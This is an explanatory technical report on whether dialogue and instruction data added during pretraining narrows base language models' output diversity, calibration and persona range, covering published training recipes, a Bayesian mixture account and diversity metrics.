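# Does dialogue data in pretraining narrow a base language model? Output diversity, calibration and the range of personas

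## What is a base model today, and how does dialogue data get into it?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. A base model is a language model that developers have trained to predict text but have not yet turned into an assistant. A persona is the author, speaker or character whose text the model is producing, and a base model can produce many of them. For example, given the opening of a court judgment, it continues as a judge, and given half of a forum argument, it continues as one of the people arguing. Chat products such as ChatGPT begin as base models, and later training gives them the assistant persona, the helpful AI character whose text they produce by default.

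For some years "base model" meant, roughly, a model trained on web text, but many developers now add dialogue data before they save the base model. Dialogue data is text in which a user addresses an assistant, such as instruction-and-answer pairs and chat transcripts, whether people or models wrote it. The concern is that such data makes a base model's outputs more alike, shrinks the range of personas it can produce, or distorts its probabilities. Testing this requires comparing two base models that differ in their dialogue data. Most published studies instead compare a base model with the assistant that developers made from it, and the differences between those two reflect a further stage of training.

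### Next-token prediction and sampling

Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every position the model takes the tokens so far and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the training text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, step by step, to reduce L.

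Over a large body of text, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose the training text continues "The coin came up" with "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A model that gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 has an average loss of about 1.20, even though always guessing "heads" would be right as often as any other guess. Next-token prediction therefore pushes a model towards the distribution of continuations in its data, and changing the data changes that distribution.

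Software generates text by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the context and repeating. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly the draw favours likelier tokens. The network gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores to probabilities in proportion to exp(zᵢ/τ). At τ = 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lowering τ shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at τ = 1, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the likeliest token approaches 1.

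### From one web corpus to staged training

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is the usual example of a web-trained base model. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and English Wikipedia. That text included plenty of conversation that people had published for others to read, in interviews, novels and forum threads, but almost no examples of a user talking to a capable AI assistant, because ChatGPT did not exist yet.

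Current training recipes are far larger and have several stages. Pretraining covers trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Mid-training, or the annealing phase, is the late part of pretraining, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) usually falls and the mix shifts to selected data. Many developers add a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The base model is the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from just before post-training, so a model is still a base model after mid-training, whatever the mid-training data contained.

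The practice was ordinary by early 2025, as OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialised data mix introduced during annealing. The pool for that mix included 17.0 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers, according to the breakdown in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). By comparison, the main pretraining corpus had 3.90 trillion tokens.

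### Dialogue data that developers mix in deliberately

The best-documented recipe is that of OLMo 2's successor. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Ai2 team describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of it web pages and most of the rest academic PDFs and code. The team kept question-and-answer pairs and chats out of this stage for two reasons. Such data rarely exists in large enough amounts to matter at that scale, and it moves benchmark scores so much that it would confuse experiments on other data sources. It came in with the 100 billion tokens of mid-training:

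| Kind of text | Tokens (billions) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 | High-scoring pages from the pretraining crawl and a science-heavy crawl |
| Code | 20.0 | Public code, half of it in model-rewritten form |
| Mathematics | 19.2 | Synthetic problems, solutions and explanations |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 | Synthetic questions on Reddit threads, Wikipedia passages and web pages |
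| Thinking traces | 8.3 | Synthetic step-by-step reasoning on maths, code and other problems |
| Instructions | 6.1 | FLAN (5.0) and the SFT set of Tülu 3, an Ai2 post-training recipe (1.1) |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0 | A filtered subset of the pretraining PDFs |

How much of this is dialogue data depends on what counts as dialogue. Instructions alone are about 6% of mid-training, and adding the synthetic questions and thinking traces brings the share to about 28%. These amounts are roughly 0.1% and 0.5% of tokens in the whole run, so any effect on the finished model would have to come from when the data is used in training rather than how much of it there is. More dialogue data enters in the long-context stage, which takes about two thirds of its tokens from the mid-training mix. That stage is 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model.

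The Olmo team included instructions and thinking traces to prepare the model for post-training, and found that they improved benchmark scores even before post-training began. The team ran mid-training on an intermediate version of the mix with and without these two kinds of data, holding the token count constant. The average benchmark score was 48.8 without them and 50.7 with them, and the largest gain was in mathematics, from 43.1 to 48.7. This is a rare direct comparison of base models with and without dialogue data. But the team removed both kinds of data together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, and it tested whether answers were correct but did not measure their variety.

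A smaller test in *Olmo 3* compared ways of formatting chat data. Chat models usually mark the start and end of each turn with special tokens. When the team left these tokens in the Tülu 3 data, the base model printed them in its answers, the grading software could not read the results, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.4 to zero. When the same template was written as ordinary text instead of special tokens, the score was 46.0. The team dropped the template and put blank lines between messages. Olmo 3's base models were therefore trained on chat data without the markers that would have set it apart from other text.

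NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists fifteen categories of pretraining data, including synthetic "SFT-style" sets for general knowledge, science and code. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes the same three kinds of SFT-style data. Its data mix changes once, after about 15 trillion tokens, when pretraining is roughly 75% complete, and the second phase favours quality over diversity. That phase is therefore some 5 trillion tokens long, fifty times the length of Olmo 3's mid-training, so the distinction between pretraining and a finishing stage means little at this scale.

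NVIDIA also publishes data of this kind, and other developers reuse it. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on an Italian model, reports adding NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 dataset to improve instruction-following and reasoning. It describes the dataset as wholly synthetic, with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models writing multiple-choice questions with worked solutions, as well as code, mathematics and reading-comprehension exercises. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) uses the same dataset in its annealing phase, with two passes over the maths and code parts and one over the general part. Counting the repeated passes, general questions make up only about 15% of what the dataset contributes. The "dialogue data" in a modern base model is thus often closer to exam questions with worked answers than to chat. A few model families supply much of the wording, which then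 passes into base models that other companies train.

Developers of other widely used models disclose less. Alibaba's Qwen team reported totals of 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. It said that earlier Qwen models generated trillions of Qwen3's tokens, in formats including question-answer pairs and instructions, but did not give the share of each format. Meta described Llama 3.1's data by subject (general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, code, other languages) and reported a final annealing stage on high-quality sources. It did not list instruction data as a category, but such data could still be present, since an instruction about algebra would count as mathematics. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much dialogue data is in the Qwen and Llama base models, which are among those researchers use most.

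### Web pages rewritten as questions and answers

In the second route, a language model rewrites ordinary documents such as web pages, often as questions with answers, and the developer trains on the rewritten text. For Olmo 3's mid-training, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. The resulting 5.9 billion tokens keep much of the information in the threads but little trace of the people who wrote them.

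In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) convert an entire pretraining corpus into pairs of queries and answers. They start with about 21.5 million real queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction sets. After they filter these, a small model replaces specific details with blanks, producing about 18 million templates, such as a request to compare one unnamed thing with another. For each web document, a search system finds templates that can be filled in and answered from the document. A second model fills in the blanks and assembles an answer, at least 80% of which must be copied from the document. A judge model then scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers keep only pairs that score 4 or more.

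FineInstructions produced roughly 1.08 billion instruction pairs from a corpus of about 300 billion tokens, using 4.3 million different templates, none of which accounts for more than 0.09% of the pairs. In contrast to NVIDIA's dataset, it uses a user-assistant format but takes most of the wording of the answers from the original pages.

Patel and colleagues argue that the conversion brings training closer to what users will later ask of the model and avoids wasting computation on page footers and other noise. They also expect it to help the model absorb knowledge. To test it, they trained models of 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on equal numbers of tokens, using either the original documents or the instructions made from them. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge questions, the model trained on documents scored 24.0% and the one trained on instructions scored 33.0%. On AlpacaEval,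 a judge model compared the two models' answers to realistic requests and chose the instruction-trained model's answer 63.6% of the time.

Neither model had any separate post-training, so this is also a comparison of base models with and without dialogue data, though an extreme one. It again measures the quality of answers. The authors concede that standard pretraining probably does better on general text by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss), which they chose not to report. They add that their model consistently writes long answers and gives short ones a low probability. This change in the probabilities the model assigns to text came from the data alone.

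Rewriting also complicates the most explicit claim that a base model was trained without instruction data. In 2026 the American company Arcee AI released three checkpoints from the training of Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters. Preview is a lightly post-trained chat model. Base was trained on the full 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase was saved after 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate began to fall. In its announcement, *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI states that most "base" releases contain some instruction data and that TrueBase contains none. It repeats this in the model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, and offers the checkpoint to researchers who want to study what pretraining data alone produces.

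It is less clear what the remaining 7 trillion tokens added. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) divides the data into three phases, with the later ones shifting from general web text towards code, mathematics and science, and towards higher-quality text within each. The report lists no instruction data in those phases, but it does list some in the context extension that followed. That stage, of about 117 billion tokens, includes FLAN and instruction-style maths and code to preserve instruction-following and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. It is not stated whether the released Base includes that stage. The accounts also differ on the length of the phases. Arcee AI gives 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, while the technical report's ratio of 13:4:3 works out at about 11, 3.4 and 2.6 trillion. On either account, TrueBase comes from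 the first phase.

The technical report also describes a mix of 20 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion are synthetic. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens are rephrased web pages, and one rephrasing method converted pages into question-and-answer pairs. TrueBase very probably trained on such pairs too, since Sirovatka and colleagues describe the phases as the same mixture with more maths and code in the later ones. "No instruction data" then means only that nobody added an instruction dataset, not that the model never trained on questions with model-written answers. TrueBase is still one of the cleanest large checkpoints available, but differences between it and Base could also come from 7 trillion extra tokens, a different subject mix and a lower learning rate.

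### Chatbot text on the open web

Dialogue data can also enter by a third route, without the developer choosing to add it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted answers from it and its rivals on websites, in forums and in code repositories. Later web crawls collect these answers, including the stock phrases assistants use to refuse requests. Olmo 3's main web data, for example, runs to the end of 2024, so it includes two years of such text.

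Measurements of how much chatbot text ends up in pretraining corpora are scarce. The best evidence that developers consider the amount significant is that one of them worked to remove it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a base model, MAI-Base-1, pretrained on 30 trillion tokens without any text that language models had generated for the purpose. Citing the prevalence of AI-generated content on the web, the team scored pages with its own detector and inspected websites by hand, then removed those with extensive AI-written content. The published page counts do not show how much text this removed. The language models used to clean documents could keep or delete passages but not write new ones. The 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training came from the same corpus, with no new or synthetic sources. The company's regulatory filing, Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026),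 is consistent with this: synthetic text was used in post-training, while in pretraining models were used only to classify, caption and label data.

Microsoft AI argues that abilities copied from other models are quicker to acquire but leave a model less steerable and less robust, and that a model should learn directly from human knowledge. These reasons have little to do with variety or personas. The exclusion may also be incomplete, because no detector catches everything and the web pages date from as late as September 2025. Code makes up 54.6% of MAI-Base-1's pretraining tokens and general web text 14.9%, so it differs from an older web-trained model such as GPT-3 in much more than its lack of dialogue data.

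Chat data can also shape a corpus without entering it. The Olmo team trained a small classifier on examples of good and bad text to decide which web pages were good enough for pretraining. *Olmo 3* reports that the good examples came from OpenHermes-2.5 (a set of synthetic instructions), a collection of plain-language explanations on Reddit, and two sets of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. Pages that resembled these scored higher, and the team repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and discarded the lowest. People wrote most of those pages, and a count of dialogue data would exclude them, but their resemblance to a chatbot's answers helped determine how often the model trained on them.

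## Why might dialogue data narrow a base model, and why might it not?

In theory, dialogue data should narrow a base model only when the prompt resembles that data and the answers in the data vary more narrowly than the continuations of similar prompts in other text. This follows from a simple account of next-token prediction, in which the model averages over the people who might have written the text so far. Trained networks depart from this account in several ways, some of which would make the narrowing stronger or spread it to other prompts.

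### An average over possible authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on an artificial version of an encyclopedia in which each article has one author and the authors disagree. The dataset contained 10,000 short documents by three types of author. The collection contradicts itself, but each document reflects its author's beliefs. A model will therefore predict the end of a document better if its prediction depends on which type of author the opening suggests.

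Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same idea as an equation:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the context, u is a continuation, and z is the author's state, including their beliefs, emotions and goals. p(z | c) is the probability of each author given the context, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that this author writes u next. Sampling from the model is like picking a plausible author and letting them write. If the context gives little evidence of who is writing, many authors remain plausible and the samples vary widely.

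The training data doesn't label z, so the model has to infer it from the text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie and colleagues (2021) showed that this can happen in a simplified setting, where the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random text generators with an unobserved state). A model trained on such a mixture can learn from examples in its prompt by implicitly inferring what they have in common.

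Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, so training favours keeping the whole mixture of authors. Suppose a rare kind of author writes 1% of the continuations in some context, but the model gives them a probability of only 0.01%. Its average loss in that context is then about 0.036 nats above the minimum. This penalty is small, but it always pushes the model to give the rare author more probability. Reinforcement learning has no such pressure built into the reward, since a model can score well by giving one good answer every time.

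Kang and colleagues say that a model matches its data only in an idealised limit, with representative data and complete training. In that limit, dialogue data can add new authors to those the model represents, but it cannot make the model forget the others.

### How much weight the dialogue gets

Suppose a fraction e of the training text is dialogue data and the rest is other text. Let p_d(c) be the probability of the context c in dialogue data, and p_w(c) its probability in other text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that c comes from dialogue data is:

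w(c) = e·p_d(c) / [e·p_d(c) + (1 − e)·p_w(c)]

The model's prediction is then a weighted average of how the two kinds of text continue:

p(u | c) = w(c)·p_d(u | c) + [1 − w(c)]·p_w(u | c)

If e = 1% and the context is 1,000 times as likely in dialogue data as elsewhere, the weight is 0.01 × 1,000 / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99), or about 91%. If the context is equally likely in both, the weight stays at 1%. The table gives the weight for other values.

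| How much likelier the context is in dialogue data | e = 0.1% | e = 1% | e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 times | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 100 times | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 91% | 99% |

A ratio of 1,000 is easy to reach because the ratios for successive tokens multiply. Ten tokens in a row, each twice as likely in dialogue data as in the other data given what came before, produce a ratio of 1,024. A polite one-sentence request could be enough. A small share of dialogue data could therefore matter. Instructions are only about 0.1% of Olmo 3's training tokens, but on this account they would supply half of the prediction in a context with a ratio of 1,000.

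Suppose that when someone asks for a metaphor for time, 80% of the answers in dialogue data compare it to a river, while other text does so 10% of the time. If the model puts a weight of 91% on dialogue data, about 74% of its samples will use the river. With a weight of 1%, about 11% will. The theory therefore predicts marked narrowing for prompts that look like requests to an assistant, and very little in the middle of a novel or a forum thread.

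By the same arithmetic, dialogue data can also increase variety. The entropy of a mixture (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) is never lower than the weighted average of the entropies of its parts. If a quiz site follows every question with a one-word answer, dialogue data that explains the answer adds a kind of continuation the model would otherwise rarely produce. Dialogue data narrows the model only if its answers are more uniform than the text they displace.

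Formatting also affects how much influence dialogue data has. If every dialogue in the training data opens with a special marker, p_d(c) is close to zero for any context without one, so the dialogue has almost no influence there. The Olmo team dropped such markers from Olmo 3's chat data, which makes it easier for that data to influence the model's predictions on ordinary questions that resemble it.

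### Evidence that narrowing depends on context

The clearest measurements of this dependence come from post-trained models. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

A model's next-token entropy, H, is the sum of −p ln p over every token in the vocabulary, where p is the probability the model gives that token. It is measured in nats, and exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. In one study, five chat models held conversations on 30 open-ended topics, with a small Qwen model playing the user. Entropy was much lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats (about 1.02 options per token) on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats (about 5.7 options) on web text without chat formatting.

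These numbers combine the effect of the assistant's role with the effect of the text being the model's own, because the model had written only the assistant's turns. To separate the two, Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other models, presenting each answer as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn and as plain text. Entropy fell both when the model had written the text and when the text appeared as an assistant's turn. In the matching base model, entropy did not differ between the post-trained version's answers and those of other models, and formatting made only a modest difference. Most of the effect therefore came from post-training. Meta does not disclose how much dialogue data went into the Llama base model, so it is unclear whether dialogue data caused the remaining formatting effect.

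The Olmo 3 32B base model did train on dialogue data, and it too showed essentially no drop in entropy on its own text. In later checkpoints, entropy fell after SFT only in assistant turns, then in the other formats after preference optimisation. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so this is evidence that imitating example answers can narrow a model's output in a particular role, without any reward for preferred answers. But SFT trains the model intensively on marked assistant turns, whereas the base model had seen a small amount of dialogue without markers.

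Kang and colleagues describe a deeper difference between post-training and pretraining on dialogue. Post-training is meant to produce one consistent voice, so the personality part of z no longer depends much on the context. Dialogue data in pretraining keeps that dependence but changes how much weight each author gets. If this is right, results from chat models overstate the effect of dialogue data on a base model, especially outside chat.

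Some evidence also suggests that models revise their guess about the author gradually, as Bayes' rule implies. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a test on text written in the voices of three characters. When the prompt did not mention the character, the model gave the first tokens a very low probability, but over several dozen tokens its predictions approached those it made with the right character in the prompt. The paper's interpretation, which it calls speculative, is that the model shifts from the assistant to the character as evidence accumulates. The models had been through post-training, which makes the assistant a much stronger starting assumption than it would be in a base model.

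Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that base models produced more similar metaphors when the prompt began in the voice of a cheerful assistant. That fits the mixture account, although they favour the explanation that the preference for certain answers comes from pretraining in general. They did not examine the pretraining data, and prompting alone cannot show which documents a preference came from.

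### Real models are already narrower than their data

A trained network does not reach the ideal limit even when dialogue data plays no part. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took 20,000 openings of three to five tokens from the training data of three base model families. They compared the next few tokens in the data with those the models produced. Their main measure estimates the effective number of distinguishable continuations, after allowing for the variety of the openings.

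For OLMo, the figure was 339 in the training data and 297 in samples drawn directly from the model's probabilities, a drop of 12%. The drop was about 8% for Pythia and GPT-Neo, two older model families whose training corpus was assembled before ChatGPT, so chatbot text cannot explain it. Lower variety in a base model than in its training data therefore doesn't prove that dialogue data caused the loss. The test covers only fragments of a few words, and a loss of variety at that scale may not carry over to the ideas in a whole essay.

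Sampling settings can widen the gap. When Wu and Farnia always chose the most likely token, OLMo's figure fell to 219. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that when the Llama base model continued a piece of web text at a temperature of 1, entropy stayed roughly flat, but at lower temperatures it fell as the passage went on. Unsurprising tokens in the context made the next prediction more confident, so an early loss of variety reduced variety in the rest of the sample.

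### When dialogue data comes last

The mixture account leaves out the order of the training data, which affects what a model learns. Developers often put dialogue data near the end of training, when fewer updates remain to overwrite what the model learns from it. But the learning rate is also falling by then, so each example changes the weights less.

Kotha and Liang (2026) show in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* how strongly the learning rate matters. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens of mostly web text, with a pool of only 4 million tokens from a target domain, and measured how well the models predicted new text from that domain. When the target was mathematics, the models did far better if the learning rate stayed high until the last 10% of training and then fell than if it fell throughout. Lowering it throughout would have required about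 28 times as much target data to do as well. Late data can therefore affect a model more than its share of the tokens suggests.

Placing dialogue data late in pretraining could have the same effect as a larger e in the equation. If a 0.1% share acted like a 1% share, the weight on dialogue would rise from 50% to 91% in a context 1,000 times more likely in dialogue than in other text, but it would still be only 1% in a neutral context. The size of any such boost for dialogue data is unknown, and Kotha and Liang's figure for mathematics does not translate directly into a value of e.

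Other schedules can reverse the advantage of placing data last. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs that introduced mathematical text at different points. With a constant learning rate, models predicted mathematics best when all of it came at the end. When the learning rate fell throughout the final stretch of training, they did better if the mathematics came earlier, mixed with web text. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) likewise found that high-quality data can be most effective well before the end of training. Knowing that a developer added dialogue data last is therefore not enough to tell how much the data changed the model.

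Under both learning-rate schedules, the models generally got worse at predicting ordinary web text as the mathematics data became more concentrated at the end of training. This forgetting matters more for persona range than a good fit to the new data does. If a model gets worse at predicting novels and forum threads, its range of personas may shrink even in contexts where dialogue has almost no weight.

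Mixing earlier kinds of data into later training limits how much a model forgets. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), models trained first on artificial data, such as sequences of nested brackets, and then on web text. Their predictions of the artificial data began to worsen as soon as web text replaced it. When the artificial data instead made up 5% of every batch, the models kept improving on it. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, more than a quarter of the tokens come from web pages, which the model might otherwise forget. That share is far above 5%, though 5% may not be the right amount for other kinds of data.

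Developers can do this without giving up the benefits of dialogue data. Kotha and Liang's target domains also included FLAN, the instruction collection in Olmo 3's mid-training. Adding web text to the final stage made the FLAN data about twice as effective, and moving some of the FLAN data earlier as well raised that to almost five times. The researchers measured only the loss on the target, so the experiment does not show how many personas the model could still produce.

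Dialogue data in mid-training might protect variety during post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) sketches a mathematical argument that forgetting during post-training depends partly on how far the model starts from its best possible loss on the post-training data. Mid-training on similar data shortens that distance, which lowers an upper limit on forgetting, though the actual forgetting may not change. The argument concerns the model after post-training, so a narrower base model could still lead to a broader chat model.

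### Repeated passes over a small set

Dialogue datasets usually give one answer to each prompt, even when hundreds would be valid. The loss on any single prompt is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. In a single pass over a large dataset, similar prompts with different answers counteract this by pushing the model to spread its probability over several answers, but a model trained for many passes over a small dataset can memorise the answers.

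In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Olmo 3 7B on worked reasoning, holding the number of updates at 51,200. One pass over 51,200 examples gave an average score of 17% on three reasoning benchmarks, whereas 32 passes over 1,600 examples gave 39%. By then, the model's top guess matched every token in the training answers they checked. On new answers of the same kind, its entropy fell and its loss rose with repetition, so it became more confident while predicting less well.

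A developer who looked only at benchmark scores would have seen a large improvement. But this was post-training on a narrow task, and pretraining uses much less repetition. In one pretraining experiment, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that loss on new text kept falling until the 16th pass and then rose. The paper also cites earlier work in which repeating data up to about four times did almost no harm. The German-English model was trained on two passes over NVIDIA's synthetic maths and code, well within that range, so repetition alone gives little reason to expect narrowing in that model.

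### Answers from a few teacher models

The arithmetic above depends on how uniform the dialogue answers are, and answers written by chat models tend to be more uniform than people's. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had models answer the questions in Dolly, a dataset with human-written answers. On a scale where higher means less shared wording, the human answers scored 89 and the models' answers 80. The human answers also added new words much faster as the amount of text increased. They were only slightly more varied in meaning, scoring 0.97 against 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because general questions leave little room for different content.

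Film reviews show a similar pattern. *EPSVec* (2026) compared the first three words of real reviews with those of reviews written by instruction-tuned models. The models used far fewer different openings, and new ones became rarer as the number of reviews grew. Their reviews were also easier for a classifier trained on real reviews to label as positive or negative, because they rarely expressed the mixed feelings found in human reviews.

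Generating the dialogue data with several models may reduce narrowing. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama chat models on answers from either one model or several, then tested how well they predicted human answers. The models trained on several sources did better. However, the single source was always a Llama model, so we can't tell whether the other models did worse because they had only one source or because that source was a closely related model. The experiment also started from chat models, so for base models it is at most a reason to suspect that a dataset written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models is narrower than its number of questions implies.

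The way a developer builds the data can also make it more varied. In FineInstructions, Patel and colleagues used most templates fewer than 1,000 times each. About half of the instructions come from templates based on GooAQ, a set of search-engine questions, and another 27% from templates based on Reddit questions. By their fitted formula, the number of templates grows slowly with the corpus, increasing about 1.7 times when the number of documents increases tenfold. Because the answers mostly reuse the wording of web pages, they may well be more varied than a chatbot's, even though every document has the form of a question and an answer.

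### Copying a chatbot's habits without preference training

The essayist gwern makes the broadest version of the argument about teachers in *Generative AI mode collapse*. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers where many would be valid. gwern attributes it to post-training, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers. The examples include chat models that turn every poem into rhyme and cannot produce random numbers. According to gwern, models that never had preference training also learn to imitate ChatGPT's mode collapse, because people use its output all over the internet, and researchers and companies use it to write, rate and rewrite training data.

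The essay gives no measurements for this, but next-token prediction is a plausible mechanism. If thousands of ChatGPT poems in a corpus rhyme, a model that fits the corpus well will learn that poems in such contexts rhyme, even if no one rewards it for rhyming. But it needs enough examples. A single transcript in which ChatGPT picks the number 7 doesn't show how often it would pick 7 again, so the model should learn ChatGPT's habits less well on rare requests than on common ones.

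The mixture account also suggests that chatbot text on the web could narrow a model in more contexts than a dataset of labelled chats would. This text often appears without the question that produced it, as part of an ordinary web page. A base model trained on enough of it could write more uniform reviews and articles even when nothing in the prompt looks like a request.

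## How can narrowing be measured and traced to dialogue data?

To test for narrowing, researchers need a measure of how varied or well calibrated a model's outputs are, and two base models that differ only in their dialogue data. Many measures exist, though errors can raise many of them as much as real variety does. Suitable pairs of models are much rarer.

### Distances between samples

One common method is to sample a model several times on the same prompt and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance, and the mean pairwise embedding distance is the average of this distance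 over all pairs of answers. Suppose a model writes two stories about dragons, with a cosine of 0.9, and one about a bank robbery, with a cosine of 0.3 to each of the others. The distances are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so the mean is 0.5.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. For K answers, software puts the similarities in a K × K matrix, divides it by K and computes its eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

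Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all answers are identical, to K, when all are unrelated. For the three stories, the eigenvalues are about 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03, which give a score of about 2.1.

Sets of answers with the same mean distance can have different Vendi scores. If a model gives two unrelated answers, each twice, the mean distance between the four answers is 0.67 and the Vendi score is 2. If it gives four answers that all differ from one another by 0.67, the mean distance is the same, but the Vendi score is about 3.5. For a sense of scale, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) drew 16 samples per prompt from the Olmo 3 7B base model and found a mean distance of 0.32 and a Vendi score of about 3.4 across 15 tasks.

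Both measures depend on what the embedding model captures. If it mostly captures topic, it may place a comic dragon story close to a tragic one and miss a loss of variety in voice, which matters for persona range. Measures of wording can miss a loss of variety in ideas, because a model can phrase one idea in many ways. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the base model with a post-trained version on story prompts, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The wording score alone would have suggested a large gain in diversity.

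Some researchers don't use embeddings. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had a judge model label each story on eight attributes, such as its genre, location and main character's name, and computed the entropy of the labels. If half the stories take place in a castle and half in a forest, the entropy for location is ln 2, or 0.69. This method shows which attributes have become more uniform, but it misses changes in anything the labels leave out.

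### Comparisons with a known target

For questions with a right answer, the usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by the model's confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group has a gap of 15 points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. ECE is also a poor guide to variety.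 *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no consistent link between changes in ECE and changes in the variety of wording.

When all answers should be equally likely, as with a random number from 1 to 10, researchers can measure the distance from a uniform distribution. With k options and probabilities pᵢ, the χ² (chi-squared) distance is:

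χ² = k Σ (pᵢ − 1/k)²

A model that picks numbers from 1 to 10, choosing 7 with a probability of 0.28 and every other number with a probability of 0.08, has a χ² distance of 0.36 on a scale from 0 (uniform) to 9 (the maximum for ten options). Small samples inflate the estimate, so a uniform generator scores 0.09 on average with 100 draws. The measure also ignores order, so a model that repeatedly counts from 1 to 10 scores zero although its next number is predictable.

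MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares a collection of model texts with a collection of human texts. It embeds all the texts, sorts them into clusters and records the fraction of each collection that falls in each cluster, giving P for the human texts and Q for the model texts. For every blend R of the two, from all P to all Q, it computes exp(−5·KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−5·KL(P‖R)), where KL(P‖R) = Σ p ln(p/r) measures how badly R describes P. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The score is 1 when P and Q are identical. If human texts split 50–50 between two clusters and model texts split 90–10, the score is about 0.67.

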